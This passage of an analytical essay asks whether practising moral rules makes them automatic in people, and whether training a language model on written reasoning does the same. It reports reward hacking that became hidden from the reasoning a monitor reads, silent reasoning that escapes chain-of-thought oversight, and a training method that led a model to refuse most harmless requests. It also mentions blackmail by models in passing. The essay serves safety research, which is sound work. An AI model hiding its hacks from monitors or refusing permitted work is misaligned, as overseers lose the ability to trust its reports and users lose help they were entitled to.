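| Alphabet arithmetic | Response times | Much faster, but not with new letters | To the end of practice |
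| Bat-and-ball problems | First and second answers | Many more correct first answers | Two months, somewhat weaker |
| An if-then plan | Behaviour, in many trials | Small average improvement | Varies |
| A daily act | People's own ratings | Felt automatic after a median of 66 days | To the end of the study |
| Strategies against prejudice | Implicit tests, concern about bias | More concern, mixed test results | Eight weeks in one trial |
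| Moral philosophy | Votes, emails, meals and more | Almost no difference from other professors | |
| Reasons to eat less meat | Dining records | 5 to 10 points fewer meals with meat | Three years |
| Ethics for financial advisers | Misconduct records | About a quarter less misconduct | Years |
| Pausing | Arrests, answer times | Fewer arrests in some trials, slower answers | Arrests: until the 2009 programme ended |
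| Questioning first impressions | Force and arrests | 23% less force | Clear for four months |
| Self-control | Self-reported crime and violence | Less of both | Ten years |

Most of these people changed, but the change may not have become automatic. Researchers tested for speed or low effort only in alphabet arithmetic, the bat-and-ball studies and some laboratory work on if-then plans, and hardly any of that work involved a moral rule. The timed answers in Chicago became slower, and the evidence on meals, misconduct and violence is only a record of what people did.

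### Four conditions that might matter

A recognisable cue seems to help. Drivers who had planned for getting stuck behind a slow vehicle sped less when it happened. People who had learned the bat-and-ball problem could spot another problem of the same kind, but not the one about carpenters. Student emails are also very clear cues, but ethics professors answered hardly more of them than their colleagues did. Presumably their training had not linked the cue to an action.

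The amount of practice is a poor guide to how long a change lasts. Participants in Monrovia were less violent for ten years after eight weeks of intensive training, but a single talk was enough to make people eat less meat for three years. Practice after the lesson may explain part of this, though it may not have been enough to make the change last for the police officers. There is better evidence that consistent practice matters, but it comes only from the laboratory, where Logan's participants gained less from repetition when they alternated between two questions about the same letters.

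Pausing could itself be a skill that becomes automatic with practice. *The Proceduralization of Metacognitive Skills* proposes that people learn to control their attention and emotions through the same stages Anderson described for other skills. This would explain how a boy in a fight could pause without remembering a lesson, but the idea is still theoretical.

The bat-and-ball learners got quick feedback and the philosophers did not, but such feedback probably matters more for whether a response is correct than for whether it is automatic. Children learn stereotypes without it, and the stereotypes still come to mind automatically.

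One would also expect people to fail when they have a strong motive to break the rule, and students did drop an if-then plan once it cost them money. But the men in Monrovia had more to gain from breaking the rules than almost anyone else in the tables, and the most violent of them changed most. They may also have had more to lose, since robbery is dangerous, and they certainly had more room to improve.

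The eleven cases differ in so many ways at once that one can find support in them for nearly any condition. To test the conditions properly, researchers would have to vary one at a time. For example, they could give two groups of police officers the same training, but tell only one group after each shift where its first impressions had been wrong.

### When a quick judgment deserves trust

Kahneman spent much of his career showing how experts' intuitions go wrong, while the psychologist Gary Klein studied experts whose intuitions were very good. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) tried to identify where they disagreed and found that they mostly agreed.

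Klein had interviewed commanders of firefighting crews, who have no time to compare options. They usually thought of one plan, imagined carrying it out, and went ahead if they saw no problem. Other researchers studied nurses who could tell that a newborn was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, though at first the nurses couldn't explain how. Kahneman's formative experience was interviewing candidates for officer training in the Israeli army as a young man. He felt sure he could tell who would do well, and he still felt sure after results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless.

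Kahneman and Klein conclude that an intuition deserves trust if two conditions are met. The situation must contain valid cues, which are things the person can notice that are reliably connected to what happens next. The person must also have had the chance to learn those connections through long practice with quick, clear feedback. A nurse judging whether a newborn is sick meets both conditions, because the illness shows early signs and she soon finds out whether she was right. A stockbroker lacks valid cues, because a share's price would already reflect any public information that could predict it. In a 1992 review that they cite, experienced accountants, livestock judges and test pilots did well, while stockbrokers, court judges and people who select staff did badly.

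Feedback can also mislead. An early twentieth-century doctor seemed able to predict which patients were about to get typhoid, but he was infecting them himself by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients. The same could happen in moral judgment. An officer who expects hostility might speak harshly to a man he has stopped, then take the man's harsh reply as proof that he was right.

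Some moral situations meet both conditions. Someone who makes a cruel joke can often see at once that a friend is hurt, so tact may be learnable in roughly the way nursing is. But a manager who rejects an applicant never finds out how well that person would have done. And when the question is whether eating meat is wrong, people don't even agree on what would show that an answer was mistaken.

A person can therefore have good moral intuitions about some things and poor ones about others. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is the rule among professionals. A manager who quickly notices when a colleague is upset might still not notice that she interrupts women in meetings. She can't use her confidence to judge which of her intuitions to trust, because confidence depends more on whether the evidence fits together than on how good it is.

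One of their examples bears on whether a known rule becomes an intuition. In 1969 Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked experts in statistics, two of whom had written textbooks on it, how many participants various experiments would need. The experts relied on intuition and chose badly, although they knew the rules for calculating the number. Kahneman and Tversky advised researchers to do the calculation instead. For a rule like that, a habit of deliberating would be more useful than a faster answer.

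An intuition can be automatic without being good, and the two conditions concern whether it is good. Kahneman's impressions of the candidates formed easily and were wrong. Someone who has practised a moral rule for years without correction could likewise make moral judgments that come easily and are wrong.

### Virtue as a skill

Aristotle argued in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that we become just by doing just things, as builders learn by building. If he was right, findings about skill should apply to morality too:

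1. People acquire skills through practice, and skilled performance becomes largely automatic.
2. People acquire virtues in the same way as skills.
3. So people can acquire virtues through practice, and virtuous action becomes largely automatic.

The philosopher Julia Annas defends the comparison in *Intelligent Virtue* (2011). She thinks a learner has to understand why an expert acts as they do, not just copy them. A skilled pianist responds to the music without thinking about each note, and Annas distinguishes this from mindless routine. On her account, a virtuous cashier would count change aloud as readily as Ana does, but would stop in front of someone about to receive a present.

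The psychologists Darcia Narvaez and Daniel Lapsley have developed a similar idea of moral expertise. Narvaez (2002), in *The Expertise of Moral Character*, divides good character into ethical sensitivity, judgment, motivation and action, each with seven skills that schools could teach. Experts in other fields learn to notice things that beginners miss through extensive, focused practice with a coach. Narvaez cites a study in which auditors with more complex moral reasoning were more likely to find and report questionable entries in accounts. Telling children a story with a moral is a poor substitute for practice. In another study she cites, third graders picked out the intended theme only 10% of the time.

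When Narvaez wrote, there was little evidence that this kind of teaching works. In a pilot study, pupils in participating classrooms improved significantly in ethical identity, prosocial responsibility and prosocial risk-taking, and other pupils didn't. But this does not show that the two groups improved by different amounts. If one group gained four points and the other three, only the four-point gain might be significant, even if the one-point difference between the groups was mostly chance.

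Poor feedback is an obvious problem for comparing virtue to skill, and Aristotle saw it. He pointed out that people become bad builders, as well as good ones, by building, which is why they need a teacher. A leaking house shows that the builder did something wrong, but someone who is slightly unfair to her staff for 20 years may never hear about it.

Another objection is that people can choose not to use a skill. A chess player who loses on purpose to please a child is still a good chess player, but someone who lies whenever it helps them is not honest. Aristotle wrote that a deliberate mistake is better than an accidental one in a craft, but worse in matters of practical wisdom.

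Annas can answer that virtue includes a commitment to acting well, so a person who gives up that commitment when it goes against their interests never had the virtue. But then practising the skill may not strengthen the commitment. Narvaez treats ethical motivation as something schools can also teach. That may be right, but teaching someone to care about honesty seems harder than teaching them to spot a false entry. The business students who exaggerated their scores when nobody could identify them presumably knew what honesty required.

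Aristotle also distinguished a virtuous person from a merely self-controlled one, who does the right thing while wanting to do something else. This is close to the difference between no longer having an impulse and overruling it. So even if virtue is a skill, a record of good conduct doesn't show that someone has acquired it.

### From people to models

Someone who hopes that reasoning from principles will make a language model reliably good might argue as follows:

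1. Practice makes rules automatic in people.
2. Moral rules are no exception.
3. Training a model on written reasoning is practice in the relevant sense.
4. So a model trained this way should still behave well when it can't write out its reasoning.

Good evidence shows that practice makes people quick at applying simple rules. But they often learn a set of answers, which helps little with unfamiliar cases. If models were like people in this respect, they might behave well without written reasoning only on the kinds of request they had been trained on.

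The claim that following moral rules becomes automatic is plausible but unproven. It would be strange if this never happened, since people learn to say "thank you" without thinking. But none of the studies above tracked people from when they needed effort to apply a moral rule to when they no longer did.

The claim about training is the weakest. Let x be a request, r the reasoning and y the final answer. When developers fine-tune a model on examples that include reasoning, the loss has two parts:

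L = −log p(r | x) − log p(y | x, r)

The first part concerns the reasoning, and the second concerns the answer that follows it. The probability that the model gives the answer when it has to respond at once is p₀(y | x). The loss does not include this probability, so training on reasoning can change it only as a side effect.

Logan's participants could stop counting once they remembered that A + 2 = C, and answering from memory saved them time. The model, however, has to write out its reasoning every time, like a student who must recite the alphabet aloud before each answer. She may come to remember the answers anyway, but she mainly practises reciting. Similarly, if training on reasoning is practice, it is mainly practice at writing reasons.

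Writing out reasoning may not even be good practice at deliberating. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) examines what four reasoning models wrote in response to 1,000 harmful requests. A model that is good at mathematics can notice and correct its mistakes as it reasons, but here the reasoning mostly stayed safe from start to finish, like a "rubber-stamp", and when it did become harmful, the models didn't recover. Ri and colleagues also made models keep reasoning past the point where they would have stopped, but this didn't change how they decided. Writing more reasoning therefore probably doesn't mean weighing a request more carefully.

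### How models differ from people

Even if the training did count as practice, it might affect a model differently from how practice affects a person. People appear to have partly separate memory systems for facts and for skills. Some patients with severe amnesia can learn to read mirror-reversed words at a normal rate, though they may not remember having practised. This separation may help explain how someone can know a rule for years and not act on it. A model uses the same weights whether or not it writes out its reasoning, so anything it learns in one mode can affect the other, which makes good behaviour more likely to carry over.

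However, the same weights can produce very different behaviour in different contexts, as when a model answers a French question in French. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) found that whether a small reasoning model refused a request depended partly on its internal state and partly on the reasoning it had written. Removing that reasoning made its refusals easier to overturn.

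Developers can also reward or penalise a model's written reasoning, which nobody can do with a person's private thoughts. A parent can praise a child for giving a good reason, but can't see whether the child acted on it. However, rewarding or penalising a model's reasoning can improve the text without improving the model's behaviour.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes an example from Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon. In a small experimental training run that put pressure on the reasoning text, signs of reward hacking (getting a high score by a trick) rose by 26%, while words associated with it became 61% rarer. The share of hacks that the reasoning failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run without this pressure, that share stayed about the same.

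Hiding the reasoning from the grader may not fully solve this. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) notes that the same model writes both the reasoning and the rewarded answer, so training one can also change the other. All this weakens the inference from people to models. A model that writes excellent moral reasons after training may have learned no more than Carla did.

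Models also get far more practice. Logan's participants each completed 5,760 trials, whereas a model can train on millions of examples. These are often different cases, each seen only once or a few times, so the model has less chance to rely on remembered answers and should be more likely to learn something general. But it can still learn a crude rule, such as refusing any request that mentions a weapon, and more examples won't correct that rule unless some of them show where it fails.

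A model can work through several steps without writing anything, and this difference affects how to test models more than any other. Hashim (2026) explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that a model can do only so much in a single step of computation, so it writes down intermediate results and reads them back, much as people do on paper. But the amount it can do in one step is growing.

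OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models reason better without writing out their reasoning when the base model, the starting point for later training, has a lower perplexity. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. For a text of n tokens with loss L, it is e^(L/n), so a perplexity of 8 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between eight equally likely tokens. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for the link with perplexity. Some changes to a model's architecture also improve reasoning without writing. draganover mentions a report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, a design that runs the same layers several times before it produces a token.

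So making a model answer at once is more like taking away a person's pencil than giving her digits to remember, because the model can still do a fair amount of reasoning silently. Silent reasoning makes a capable model more likely to behave well without written reasoning. It also means that good behaviour in such a test would not show that the model follows the rule automatically, because the model might have recalled the principle and worked out what it requires.

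### Training a model to skip the steps

Developers can directly train how a model answers without written reasoning, rather than rely on a side effect. They can have the model reason in writing, keep only its final answers, and train it to give those answers immediately, using the loss −log p₀(y | x). This is much closer to what Logan thought happens in people, who also end up giving the answers without counting.

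Researchers tried this with a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. For simple puzzles, the model rephrased each question and then answered it, repeating the process several times. The researchers then trained the model on only the questions and their most common answers.

| Task | Immediate answer, before | With written steps | Immediate answer, after |
|---|---|---|---|
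| Joining the last letters of two words | 30.0% | 44.5% | 98.0% |
| Working out which side of a coin is up after several people may have flipped it | 56.1% | 77.2% | 75.7% |

On the coin task, the trained model did almost as well answering immediately as it had with written steps. On the letter task, it did far better than the method that had supplied its training answers. Part of that gain did not come from reasoning, since accuracy also rose, to 69.5%, when the researchers instead trained the model on the most common of its own immediate answers. The written steps seem to account for the remaining 28.5 points.

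The method also worked on something closer to conduct. Language models tend to agree with a user who mentions an opinion in the question. The researchers had the model rewrite such questions without the opinion and then answer them. After training on the resulting answers, the model resisted the user's opinion about as well without the rewriting step, so this small piece of good behaviour no longer depended on a written procedure.

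It failed on school mathematics. These problems may need more steps than the model could do without writing them down. The model may also have learned from too many mistakes, since only 57% of the training answers were correct. Other researchers have removed the written steps a few at a time, similar to how Anderson thought people merge steps. This works much better than removing them all at once, but not as well as letting the model write them out.

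Deliberate reasoning may become automatic more easily in newer models. *Teach Small Models to Reason by Curriculum Distillation* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning models can absorb their own reasoning and then solve hard problems almost directly. Ordinary models performed very badly when they had to absorb their own reasoning instead of imitating another model's.

Training a model to answer immediately can also produce a crude habit. Lee and colleagues tested one method that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests at once, with the same fixed text in place of reasoning. The smallest model trained this way refused 83.6% of the harmless requests in one test. The methods they compared also used different training data, so the missing reasoning may not be the only cause. Still, the refusals used in that training did not depend on any reasoning about the request, unlike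 the answers in the Llama experiments, which came from a procedure that processed each question.

Moral principles would be a harder case than coins. The researchers kept the answers that the model reached consistently, which works well when its mistakes are scattered. But if the model reasons its way to the same bad verdict eight times out of eight, the filter will keep that verdict, and training will teach the model to give it without reasoning first. Kahneman was also consistently confident in his assessments of officer candidates, even though they predicted performance poorly.

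### What the human studies can offer

Human studies are most useful here for suggesting hypotheses about models and ways to test them. Logan's work suggests that a model may have learned answers to familiar kinds of request rather than the principle behind them. Logan checked whether people were still counting by measuring how much each extra letter slowed them down, and his method could be adapted to test this in models.

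Suppose the principle is not to help anyone break into another person's account. A request for a way to guess an ex-partner's password is one step from the principle. A request for help writing a friendly quiz that asks the ex-partner for her first pet's name and her mother's maiden name is several steps away, because the model has to infer what the answers are for. Researchers could write many requests at each distance, along with harmless ones that look similar, and make the model answer immediately. If mistakes increase with each step, the model is probably reasoning silently from the principle and failing to finish all the steps before it answers. If distance makes no difference for familiar kinds of request but a large one for new kinds, the model has probably learned the answers to the familiar kinds.

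The second task could also be adapted by asking a model to give its verdict and the total of a column of numbers together, without writing anything first. If its verdicts got worse as the column got longer, they would seem to depend on computation that the addition also needed. The two tasks might not compete in a model as they do in people, so researchers would first have to try the design on problems known to need several steps.

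Other studies suggest what to vary when testing a model. Students gave up their plans when keeping to them cost money, so some tests should include cases where breaking the rule raises the model's score. The Monrovia results differed after a month, a year and ten years, and a model's behavior just after safety training may also change after several more rounds of training on other things.

None of these studies gives the probability that a practised rule will become automatic. The 66 days it took for drinking a glass of water after breakfast to feel automatic can't be converted into a number of training examples, and the drop in arrests in Chicago can't be used to predict how often a model will resort to blackmail. Even for people, nobody knows what share of the moral rules they practise become automatic. A developer who wants to know how often a model will behave well when it can't write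 out its reasoning first will have to test it in many such situations.
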